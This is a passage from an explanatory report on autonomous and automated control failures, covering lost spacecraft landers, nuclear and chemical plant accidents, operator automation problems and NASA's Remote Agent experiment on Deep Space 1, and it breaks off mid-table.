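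Schiaparelli transmitted data throughout its descent, so the board could reconstruct these steps with confidence. The board found no sign that any part had broken. It was less sure why the lander swung so fast. Wind and uneven inflation of the parachute may both have contributed, though the board calculated that pulsing of the parachute's area could explain the motion by itself. Tolker-Nielsen attributes the failure to four root causes: the parachute model, the handling of saturation, weak fault protection and poor control of subcontractors. The saturation flag mattered most, because the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

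### Hitomi, 2016

The Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi lasted 38 days after its launch on 17 February 2016. It calculated its orientation from gyroscopes, which respond quickly but drift, and a star tracker, which is slower but does not drift. Software compared the two to estimate the gyroscopes' bias, the rotation they measure when the satellite is still. Japan's space agency found that the designers had let this estimate jump after each turn to a new target so that it would settle sooner and leave more time for observation (JAXA, 2016). They relied on the star tracker to bring the estimate back down.

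Two other design choices had similar motives. The software ignored star tracker readings that differed from the estimated attitude by more than one degree, because the readings were sometimes noisy. The designers also left the Sun sensor out of the test for a wrong attitude. The sensor was accurate over only 20 degrees, while the satellite normally worked over a range of 30, so they feared that it would interrupt observations needlessly.

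On 26 March Hitomi turned to a new target, and its star tracker dropped out soon after it started tracking stars. The bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, enough to put the attitude estimate off by one degree in less than three minutes. The satellite was still, but its controller used the reaction wheels to stop a rotation that did not exist, and so set it rotating. When the star tracker came back, its correct readings were already more than one degree from the estimate, so the software rejected them for hours. Hitomi carried a second star tracker, but JAXA was still adjusting it and using only the first.

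The wheels stored more and more momentum. Magnetic devices should have removed it, but they needed a correct attitude to work. At the last contact, just after 10 a.m. Japanese time, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120. Once they passed that limit, the satellite entered a safe mode that used thrusters to turn it towards the Sun.

Those thrusters had the wrong settings. A month earlier Hitomi had extended a long bench carrying some of its instruments, which changed how its mass was distributed, and engineers had calculated new settings to match. An operator at a support company entered several negative numbers into a software tool that required them to be entered as positive. The tool had no manual, and the operator had never done this task. No one checked the result in the simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that this step had been missed.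 Under the new settings, a command to turn the satellite one way could fire thrusters that turned it the other way. The safe mode therefore made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels and the bench broke off, at about 10:37.

JAXA's simulations reproduced the main steps, and the wheel momentum they predicted almost matched the value the satellite had sent. The star tracker's dropout is the least certain step, because it happened out of contact with the ground and JAXA inferred it from later data and earlier events of the same kind. Ground stations were in contact with Hitomi three times between the first error and the breakup, and the data showed that its attitude was wrong. Ground staff were supposed to watch for a run of rejected star tracker readings, but JAXA found that the project had not explained the procedure to them well enough.

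### HAKUTO-R Mission 1, 2023

The first lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace failed in much the same way as the hypothetical lander with the altitude filter. It measured altitude with a laser rangefinder, and its software had a similar rule for rejecting readings. Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused* describes the rule as a safeguard against a hardware fault in the sensor.

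The designers' simulations left out some of the terrain on the way to the landing site. According to TechPlugged's *ispace*, the company changed the site after the critical design review, when engineers normally settle a detailed design. The new route crossed the rim of Atlas crater, and on 26 April 2023 the measured altitude jumped by about 3 km as the lander passed over it. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, notes that the reading was correct. But the software treated it as a fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

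ispace (2023) found that the lander completed its entire planned deceleration and slowed to less than one metre per second, upright, at an altitude of about 5 km. The controller was flying the last moments of a landing with 5 km still to go. The lander went on descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell. On the Moon, an object that falls from 5 km hits the ground at about 127 metres per second.

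The flight data support this account well, but it comes from ispace itself, and the company says only that the crater rim is the most likely cause of the false altitude.

### Resilience and Athena, 2025

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025 with a different fault. ispace (2025) traced the crash to an anomaly in the laser rangefinder and narrowed down its most likely causes. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reported that the instrument gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile (800 metres) from the surface, and that the data showed no problem with the software or the engines. It was not the model that had flown on the first mission, because, as jatan.space reports, the supplier had stopped making that one.

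The altitude readings came too late for the lander to slow down. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the last data showed the lander at a height of 193 metres, moving at 42 metres per second. Stopping in that distance would have taken almost four times the thrust needed to hover. Changing the filter that caused the first lander's failure would not have helped, because until then the filter had no altitude readings to accept or reject.

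Human judgement contributed to the failure of Athena, which the American company Intuitive Machines landed near the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) lists three causes that the company's chief executive, Steve Altemus, gave after a review that included outside experts: interference in the laser altimeter, difficult terrain and lighting, and the tuning of the software that recognised craters.

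Athena's flight team knew before the descent that the altimeter was noisy. Aerospace America reports that a delay would have moved the landing site outside the onboard crater maps, because the Moon turns beneath an orbiting spacecraft. The team decided to land while it still had maps to navigate by and hoped the noise would change on the way down, but it did not. Athena hit the surface at 10 to 13 metres per second while its software estimated that it was still about 400 metres up, and it came to rest on its side.

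The noise was a sensor problem, but people on the ground made the control decision to go ahead. A small map library had left them with poor options. Intuitive Machines plans to give its next lander many more crater maps and have it complete 12 orbits before landing instead of three.

### What the losses cost

Inquiry boards seldom report what a loss cost, and neither Lions nor Tolker-Nielsen gives a figure. Press reports differ slightly on the cost of Hitomi. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* calls it a $273 million satellite, without a breakdown. *The Mystery of the Hitomi Satellite Is Finally Solved* gives $286 million for the spacecraft and its instruments, which appears to exclude launch and operations.

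Either figure understates the loss to astronomy. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) gives the satellite's planned lifetime as three years, of which it completed about 3.5%. The satellite had finished its instrument checks but had not started calibration. More than 250 researchers had worked on the mission, and its instruments were meant to analyse objects 10 to 100 times fainter than those its predecessor could observe. SpaceNews notes that the loss was also a setback for NASA, ESA and the Canadian Space Agency, which had contributed to the mission. A replacement, XRISM, did not launch until 2023.

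Failed Mars missions cause long delays, because a good opportunity to launch comes only every 26 months. Mars Polar Lander, sent to look for evidence of water, was lost along with two small probes called Deep Space 2. The Los Angeles Times reported that a corrected version of the lander might not fly until 2003 or later. Schiaparelli's failure sacrificed less knowledge than most, since it was a demonstrator and sent back data on its heat shield and parachute. But the powered descent remained untested, and engineers on the next mission had to find another way to gain confidence in it.

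Some of these projects had also tried to save money on the protection they later needed. The Los Angeles Times reported an estimate that NASA's failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%. Tolker-Nielsen says Schiaparelli was constantly short of money, so the project dropped its backup electronics partway through development. Pressure to meet the launch date then encouraged shortcuts in the design of its fault protection.

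When a commercial lander crashes, its customers lose their equipment too. The first HAKUTO-R lander carried Rashid, a rover from the United Arab Emirates, and SORA-Q, a small JAXA robot, according to Universe Today's *HAKUTO-R's Software Got Confused at the Last Minute*. Resilience carried ispace's own small rover. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* reported that, after that crash, ispace expected to spend about $10 million more on its next two missions for a sturdier landing system and extra tests. That figure does not include the cost of the lost lander.

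Athena was only a partial loss. The spacecraft carried PRIME-1, a NASA drill and mass spectrometer for finding ice. FOX Weather's *Intuitive Machines' second Moon mission ends prematurely* (2025) quotes the company as saying it did some of the planned work early, before the batteries ran out. The lander could not recharge because it lay in a cold crater with its solar panels facing the wrong way.

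### Which conditions could engineers have foreseen?

In most of these cases someone had known about the dangerous condition, or could have looked it up, before the flight.

| Vehicle | Condition that led to the failure | What engineers knew or did beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Horizontal velocity rose faster than on Ariane 4 | They knew the trajectory but agreed to leave it out of the requirements |
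| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | Legs gave a false touchdown signal as they unfolded | They wrote no code to discard it |
| Schiaparelli | Lander swung very fast under its parachute | Their simulations had shown rates above 150 degrees per second |
| Hitomi | Bias estimate stayed high after the star tracker dropped out | Reviewers discussed the filter's settings and an automatic alarm, but the project changed neither |
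| HAKUTO-R | Altitude jumped by 3 km at a crater rim | Their simulations left out the terrain on the new route |
| Resilience | Rangefinder gave no altitude until too late | ispace reports no warning |
| Athena | Altimeter was noisy and shadows were long | The flight team knew about the noise before the descent |

Schiaparelli's parachute comes closest to a condition that its designers could not have predicted. Parachutes that open at supersonic speed behave erratically and are hard to model well. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the board concluded that the test would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound. Relevant knowledge did exist at NASA, where simulations with a more detailed model often exceeded the gyroscopes' limit. Athena's surroundings were also partly new. It landed closer to the south pole than any earlier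 spacecraft, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2's Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025).

These failures look easier to prevent in hindsight than they were, because investigators know which of many thousands of design decisions to examine. Lions acknowledges that reviews of a programme like Ariane 5 deal successfully with thousands of potential problems, and that an error of this type is hard to spot. The warning about Schiaparelli's rotation came from one case in a large set of simulations with randomly varied conditions.

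Knowing about each condition separately may not be enough either. Hitomi broke up only because a star tracker dropped out, the software rejected its later readings, the software did not take the Sun sensor into account, and the thrusters had the wrong settings. Engineers had considered the first three conditions and had reasons to accept them, but no one had designed a response to all four together. The faulty settings had been on board for almost four weeks without doing any harm, because the spacecraft had not yet needed the safe mode that used them.

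The cases also point to different remedies. HAKUTO-R and Hitomi would have done better if their software had relied on the sensor that disagreed with its estimate. That would not have helped Athena, whose altimeter was unreliable. Schiaparelli's software accepted correct radar readings but combined them with a false attitude. A simple plausibility check would have helped more there, since a lander still receiving radar echoes from the ground cannot be below the surface. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several such checks and believes the lander might still have landed safely after the attitude error if its software had used its other measurements well.

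Like Prokop's catalogue, published inquiries leave out most successes, and they cover spectacular losses more often than recoveries such as Voyager 2's in 2023. A filter that discards a false reading may save a spacecraft without anyone outside the project hearing of it, so these cases cannot show whether such filters do more harm than good. The more recent findings also come from companies explaining failures to their investors and customers.

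Defects that an inquiry would have found can also go unnoticed when a mission succeeds. Ariane 4 had flown without trouble with the same unprotected conversion as Ariane 5. Tolker-Nielsen argues that if Schiaparelli's saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds and the lander had touched down safely, engineers would probably never have discovered the weaknesses in its parachute model and fault protection, and the next mission could have inherited them.

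## What has failed in reactor control, and what did it cost?

The software that should have protected Schiaparelli and Hitomi relied largely on the same state estimate as the software that flew them, so a single error caused both to fail. Nuclear engineers try to avoid this by giving a plant two systems. The control system runs the plant from minute to minute, keeping power, pressure and water flow near their targets. The protection system takes no part in normal running. It compares a few measurements with fixed limits, and if they cross a limit, it performs a scram, inserting neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction.

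### Control and protection

Like a spacecraft's safe mode, the protection system doesn't need a diagnosis, so it can respond even when the control system itself is at fault. Runtime assurance applies a similar idea to software. Sweden's two nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI, describe the broader principle, defence in depth, in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007). If one level fails, the next takes over. A failure at one level must not weaken those behind it, so the levels have to be independent. Digital networks make this harder, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sponsored research on how safety equipment may communicate with other equipment in modern control rooms.

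A protection system can fail by missing a danger or by shutting down a healthy plant. Designers reduce both risks by letting several measuring channels vote. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the channels fail independently.

| Rule for shutting down | Missed danger | False shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2% |
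| Both of two channels | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of four channels | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

With two channels, the designer has to trade one risk for the other. Four channels reduce both risks, but only if they fail independently. If 1% of a channel's failures to detect a danger are common-cause failures, which disable all four channels, the chance of a missed danger is at least 0.01%, or 25 times the figure in the table.

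Averaging a system's channels can also let one faulty sensor disable a safety function. SKI and SSI describe a restart of the Swedish reactor Forsmark 2 in 2006, when one neutron detector short-circuited and gave its maximum reading, 500%. The plant used the average of its detectors to decide when to switch from low-power to full-power monitoring. The false reading raised the average above the switching level, so the low-power monitoring could no longer trigger any safety measures. A median is less sensitive to a single false reading; if nine detectors read 5% and a tenth reads 500%, the mean is 54.5%, but the median is still 5%.

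### Heat after shutdown

Decay heat, which comes from radioactive fragments in the fuel, is about 6 to 7% of the reactor's previous output just after a scram. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 MW:

3,000 MW × 0.065 ≈ 200 MW

That is enough to boil away almost 90 kg of water per second. A common approximation for how the heat declines is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the output before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year at full power, the 3,000 MW reactor still produces about 57 MW five minutes after the scram, 32 MW after an hour and 14 MW after a day. Its safety then depends on pumps, valves and electricity.

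### Three Mile Island 2, 1979

At Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, regulated the pressure. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The automatic systems shut down the turbine within two seconds. The pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor scrammed (made an emergency shutdown).

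The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it, but not whether the valve was open. The power was off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut.

A second measurement was also misleading. As NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

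Two minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island 2, two emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 3,800 litres of water per minute. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control and the system might be damaged. So about two and a half minutes later they stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 380 litres per minute. Even if all the water from this reduced flow had boiled, it would have removed only about 16 MW, whereas a 3,000 MW reactor produces about 57 MW at that stage. Three Mile Island 2 was slightly smaller, but the rest of its heat still had to leave through the steam generators or boil away the water around the fuel.

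The operators had other evidence of a leak. The temperature of the pipe below the relief valve reached 140°C, and one emergency procedure listed 93°C as a sign that the valve was open. But a slight leak had kept that pipe hot before the accident, so the crew dismissed the reading. They were also dealing with more than 100 alarms. By the time they closed a backup valve at 6.22 a.m., the top of the core was uncovered, and they did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. Parts of the core probably reached 1,900 to 2,200°C, and the core partially melted.

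Autonomous control was only one cause of this accident. The protection system stopped the chain reaction and started the emergency cooling, and the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the pumps running. But they were following their training, and their instruments misled them. Nothing in the automation kept the emergency pumps at full flow while the reactor was losing water. A week after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six potential human, design and mechanical failures.

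### Forsmark 1, 2006

Forsmark 1, a Swedish boiling water reactor, had four supposedly independent trains of emergency power. Each had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which used a battery to keep essential equipment running if the mains failed. Each train could supply half of the power required, so two were enough.

On 25 July 2006 a short circuit in the switchyard outside the plant sent a large electrical disturbance into the plant's systems. The reactor reduced its power and briefly supplied only the plant itself, then scrammed. Two of the four uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units shut themselves off. Each unit has one converter that turns alternating current into direct current, which charges a battery, and a second that turns it back into alternating current. According to the European Nuclear Society, the internal protection of the two units disconnected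 the second converter before the first. If only the first had disconnected, the battery could have kept supplying the equipment.

SKI and SSI report that all four diesels started when the plant lost outside power. But each diesel needed power from its own train's UPS to connect to the plant, so two of them stopped. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the diesels depended on the UPS units because those units powered their speed measurement. The original disturbance could disable equipment that the backup needed.

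An unrelated installation error made things worse. When one turbine slowed to 2,820 revolutions per minute, equivalent to 47 Hz on a 50 Hz grid, a protective device should have disconnected the generator and brought in another outside supply. The device did not act in time because its phases were in the wrong order.

The failed power supplies also fed part of the control room. The event report published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, records that operators struggled to supervise the plant because many readings had disappeared. After 22 minutes they manually reconnected outside power to the two trains that had lost power, and after about 45 minutes they confirmed that the reactor was stable. The core had enough cooling throughout.

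SKI and SSI classed the event as a common-cause failure that the plant's safety analysis had not foreseen. It was rated 2 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events, one level higher than it would have been without the common cause. Three weeks later, *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), found that the supplier still hadn't fully explained why two of the four UPS units had failed. Without that explanation, it was hard to rule out a similar disturbance disabling three or all four.

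Before the reactor could restart, SKI required changes to ensure that faults outside the plant could no longer disable its safety functions, according to the regulator's message on the Nordic power exchange Nord Pool (2006). Oskarshamn 1, which had a similar design, also shut down for modifications. NEA's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011) warns that the weaknesses could exist in nuclear plants generally.

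### Browns Ferry 3, 2006

Less than four weeks later, on 19 August 2006, a common cause led to a failure in the ordinary control system of an American reactor, Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama. The controllers for both recirculation pumps stopped responding, and the pumps stopped. In a boiling water reactor, these pumps push water through the core, and faster flow raises the power by sweeping away steam bubbles. The reactor was left at high power and low flow, a condition in which its power can become unstable. The operators scrammed it manually, as the procedures required.

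The cause was excessive traffic on the plant's computer network, as NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) explains. Every device on such a network has to read each broadcast message, even one meant for another device, and too many messages can make a device lock up. Tests at the plant confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers.

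The source of the traffic is less certain. A controller in the plant's water-treatment system failed at the same time, and The Register (2007) reported that it appeared to be responsible. But the NRC notes that the plant's owner could not confirm this, and the controller's manufacturer thought its failure was more likely a symptom than the cause. The owner's spokesman told The Register that the network had no connection outside the plant. An attacker inside such a network could still cause the same overload deliberately. Answering questions from Congress about the incident, NRC (2007) wrote that it was preparing a rule requiring cyber-security programmes at all nuclear plants.

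Only non-safety equipment stopped responding at Browns Ferry, so the separation between control and protection held. Even so, the NRC concluded that the event "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems". The owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor and installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching them.

A pump controller can also fail by raising the flow too high. In December 2006, while operators were shutting down Forsmark 1 for a repair, its pump control system malfunctioned and increased the flow to the full-power level. SKI and SSI report that this caused an unexpected power surge.

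### T2 Laboratories, 2007

A chemical reactor can also produce heat faster than its cooling system removes it. In Jacksonville, Florida, T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in a 9,300-litre reactor with a computerised control system. In the first step, an operator heated the ingredients until they began to react and produce their own heat. At about 182°C, the operator started a program that let water into a cooling jacket according to how fast the temperature was rising.

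On 19 December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories overheated and exploded ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem at 1.23 p.m. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The board could not determine which part had failed, but a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could have been enough. It found no evidence of a control-system malfunction or an operator error.

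In the board's tests, a second and far more violent reaction began above 199°C, only 17 degrees above the temperature at which cooling started. The co-owner who developed the process had never taken his laboratory tests above 193°C, so he had not seen it. Once that reaction began, no relief device set to open at the reactor's actual limit of 28 bar was likely to prevent an explosion. The board calculated that a device set to open at 5 bar would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction and prevented the second.

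T2 had earlier warnings. The reaction in its fifth full-scale batch ran away in 2004, but the company adjusted the recipe and continued, and a year later it made the batches a third larger. Earlier operating procedures included instructions for a loss of cooling, but the procedures in use in 2007 did not.

### The cost of accidents and of false alarms

*Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) puts the cost of the Three Mile Island accident at $973 million, a figure dated 2012. According to the NRC's chronology, workers did not finish removing the fuel until 1990 or processing 8.4 million litres of contaminated water until 1993. The reactor never ran again, while the neighbouring Unit 1 closed only in 2019, so the accident may also have prevented decades of electricity generation. The harm outside the plant was small by comparison. The NRC estimates that about two million people received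 an average dose of one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

The incident at Forsmark released no radioactive material, but the reactor stayed shut for 66 days. At its nominal electrical output of 990 MW, the lost generation was

990 MW × 24 hours × 66 days ≈ 1.57 million MWh

At an illustrative price of $50 per MWh, that is about $78 million of electricity. Oskarshamn 1 was out of service for more than five months. The explosion at T2 killed four people, including one of the owners, injured 32 and destroyed the plant. The city condemned buildings used by four neighbouring businesses, and one of those businesses closed permanently.

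An unnecessary shutdown is much cheaper. In January 2006 Oskarshamn 1 scrammed because someone had overfilled its floor drains while emptying water after a test, and it was running again two days later. For a reactor the size of Forsmark 1, two lost days at $50 per MWh would cost about $2.4 million. If L is the loss from an accident and C the cost of a shutdown, stopping the reactor is worthwhile when the chance p that it prevents the accident satisfies

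p > C/L = 2.4/973 ≈ 1/400

These costs alone would justify shutting the reactor down at fairly weak signs of danger, and including deaths or decades of lost generation would justify even more caution. But a limit tight enough to cause ten false shutdowns a year would cost $24 million annually. Each shutdown also disturbs the plant and makes it dependent on decay-heat removal. And people who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones, as happened with the hot pipe at Three Mile Island.

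Control designers therefore face conflicting demands, sometimes on the same device. The relief valve at Three Mile Island opened at a lower pressure than the one that triggered a scram, which gave the plant a chance to keep running through a brief disturbance, but the valve could also stick open. A setting that protects one component can also increase the danger to the whole plant. At Forsmark, the UPS units shut off to avoid damage from a disturbance, although the reactor needed them to keep running.

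### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the work left to people harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to operators, who have to watch for failures and take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. Those situations are rare and often the most difficult.

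Automation also takes away the practice that operators need for this role. Manual skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who takes over suddenly has to work out what the plant is doing before deciding how to respond. Bainbridge argued that watching for trouble is poor preparation, because people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

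The four events support the first part of her argument better than the second. At Three Mile Island, Forsmark and T2, people had to deal with situations the automation could not resolve, and they had misleading instruments, missing displays or no emergency instructions. Browns Ferry was simpler because the operators had a procedure to follow, which was to scram the reactor.

None of the four events clearly shows that automation had eroded operators' skills. The Three Mile Island crew had never seen that combination of events in the plant or on a simulator, but they made their worst decision by applying a rule they had learned well. At Forsmark, the operators restored power in 22 minutes despite losing many of their readings. T2's operator had to control every batch and still had little chance of stopping the runaway. Four events are too few to refute Bainbridge's argument, especially as the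 inquiries weren't designed to measure loss of skill.

The main reply to her is that training and better equipment can make up for the lost practice. According to the NRC's backgrounder, American plants overhauled operator training, improved their instruments and strengthened their ability to shut down automatically after Three Mile Island, which remains the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Automatic protection also works when people would be too slow. When a transformer exploded at the Swedish reactor Ringhals 3 in November 2006, the reactor scrammed and all its safety systems worked as they should.

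This record is good evidence that highly automated plants can operate safely, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from training, because regulators changed many other things at the same time. It also doesn't contradict Bainbridge, who recommended simulator training and regular practice at manual control, not removing automation. She argued that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training because their operators intervene so rarely. The proposed autonomous reactors would further reduce operators' practice at manual control.

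Bainbridge also recognised that instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of. But they can train operators to respond to symptoms before they know the cause. At Three Mile Island, a rule to keep the emergency pumps at full flow while the reactor's pressure was falling would have protected the core even if nobody had realised that the relief valve was open.

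## What did the first AI controller of a spacecraft show?

Engineers had written the automatic responses at Forsmark and on the lost landers in advance. In May 1999 NASA gave control of a spacecraft to software that worked out its responses in flight. Ames Research Center, a NASA laboratory in California, developed this software, Remote Agent, with JPL. It flew on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues call this the first operational use of artificial intelligence during space flight in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Remote Agent was an older kind of artificial intelligence that searched through models written by people and did not learn from data.

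Ron Garret, who worked on the software, recalled in CoRecursive's *LISP in Space* that Remote Agent was originally meant to control the whole mission. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that in March 1997 the project adopted Mars Pathfinder's flight software instead and cut Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days. It also reports that Remote Agent cost a total of $8 million to develop.

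### From goals to commands

Operators normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as spending an hour a day working out the probe's position and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three programs turned these goals into commands.

The planner started with a plan that held only the goals and the spacecraft's current state, and added activities until the plan was complete. Its model listed what each activity required. To run the engine, for example, the spacecraft needed 2,416 watts and had to point in one direction throughout, and the engine had to be in standby immediately before and after. If the spacecraft was pointing the wrong way, the planner added a turn. When a choice made the plan impossible to complete, the planner went back and tried another. Producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

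The executive turned each activity into commands and kept the required conditions true while it ran. If the camera had to stay on but its switch went off, the executive tried to turn it back on. The third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with what its model predicted after each command. It then used the same model to suggest a repair.

Most repairs didn't interrupt the plan, because the planner had scheduled some spare time for them. If none worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. Bernard and colleagues note that conventional spacecraft have fail-operational responses for only a few critical sequences, such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn, because each sequence is so expensive to analyse. Remote Agent was supposed to make such responses cheap enough for routine use.

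Remote Agent ran on top of the ordinary flight software, and a single command from the ground or from that software's fault protection could shut Remote Agent down. The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than the ordinary protection, so it could try to fix them first.

### Four simulated faults

A real fault might not occur during the experiment, so the team fed Remote Agent false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes four simulated faults.

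| Date | Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Camera's power switch stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's use of power |
| 21 May | Electronics unit failed | Reset the unit |
| 21 May | Sensor gave a false reading | Identified the sensor as faulty, not the device it measured |
| 21 May | Thruster stuck off | Changed to a different set of thrusters |

The response to the camera fault involved the whole system. The executive first tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, and the planner started again only when Livingstone had no more repairs to suggest. For the thruster fault, Livingstone could infer from the error in the spacecraft's attitude that one of two valves had stuck. It could not determine which, but changing the set of thrusters would work in either case.

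These results show that diagnosis, repair and replanning worked together on a real spacecraft's computer. They are much weaker evidence about how the system would handle unanticipated situations, because the team chose the four faults in advance and modeled only the subsystems and faults the experiment needed.

### Many simple tests, few realistic ones

A planner can produce far more sequences of commands than anyone can test. The most realistic testbeds were also busy, hard to set up and no faster than real time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. So engineers ran most tests on simple simulators, which could skip idle time and finish a six-day scenario in under an hour.

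| Testbed | Hardware | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Ordinary computers, simulated spacecraft | 35 times real time | 269, of the planner alone |
| "Babybed" | Ordinary processor, simulated spacecraft | 7 times real time | More than 300 |
| "Papabed" | Flight processor, simulated spacecraft | Real time | 10 |
| "Hotbench" | Spare flight hardware where feasible | Real time | 10 |
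| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware where feasible | Real time | 2 |

The team repeated the first two sets for each of six software releases. It expected the results to hold on the real spacecraft because Remote Agent exchanged the same commands and readings with the flight software on every testbed. This reasoning is reasonable for predicting which plan the planner will choose but weak for predicting timing, which depends on the processor and what else is running.

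The tests also missed some problems in the planner. Engineers had chosen scenarios so that every pair of values, such as a certain turn time with a certain engine start-up time, occurred in at least one test. But one problem appeared only for particular combinations of three values: the turn time, the engine start-up time and the time until the next chance to photograph asteroids. Engineers had also assumed in the tests that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Later, the project team shortened the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the spare time between activities and made planning harder.

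It was too late to redo the whole set of tests, so the engineers concentrated on when the planner might have to replan, which could be at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. They worked out by hand the 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between those times, which found two more bugs. The planner would still fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure in case that happened.

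By then the team preferred to leave some known bugs in place rather than change the code. Engineers proposed 66 changes from January 1999, and a review board rejected 18 of them, including six of the last ten. Every change altered a system that had already been through several rounds of tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat them. The board often chose to restrict the scenario so that a bug would not arise.

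JPL reported that engineers ran the program about 3,000 times on the ground, and Havelund and colleagues count more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. The executive never deadlocked in these tests. Clean runs like these put a statistical limit on how often an error occurs, but only under conditions like those tested.

### The engine that did not stop

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11.04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. Almost at once, the team noticed that the planner was abandoning and retrying choices far more often than it had in a ground test the day before. Engineers later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Remote Agent then dealt with the stuck camera switch, and the ion engine started on schedule.

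At about 7 a.m. the next day, after 20 hours, the team saw that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The executive was no longer carrying out the plan, although its telemetry indicated that Remote Agent was otherwise healthy. A watchdog timer that checked only for such signals would not have ordered a restart. The team found the problem because they knew when the engine should have stopped. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so they used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to collect information before ending the run.

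By late afternoon they had traced the fault to a missing critical section, a stretch of code that the computer must finish before switching to another part of the program.

### How a process can miss an event

Engineers at Ames had found the same kind of error two years earlier, in another part of the executive. That part kept a table of the conditions that running tasks depended on, such as "camera on", and a database of the conditions that actually held. A background process compared the two. To save computing time, it slept until an event, meaning a change in either one, woke it up. A counter recorded how many events had occurred, so that the process would not overlook one that came while it was busy. It could nevertheless miss an event in four steps:

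1. The process compares the table with the database and finds no conflict.
2. It checks the counter, which has not changed since it last woke. It therefore decides to sleep.
3. Before it goes to sleep, the camera fails. The counter goes up and a signal goes out, but a signal can only wake a process that is already asleep.
4. The process carries out its decision and goes to sleep. The conflict remains undetected.

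In this version of the error, the next change in the table or database would at least wake the process again. The engineers suggested putting the check and the decision to sleep in one critical section, so that no event could occur between them.

The error in flight was worse because it involved two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), and each relied on the other to wake it. Thread A waits for event 1 and then signals event 2, while thread B waits for event 2 and then signals event 1. Suppose thread A last read the counter for event 1 as 7.

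| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter for event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
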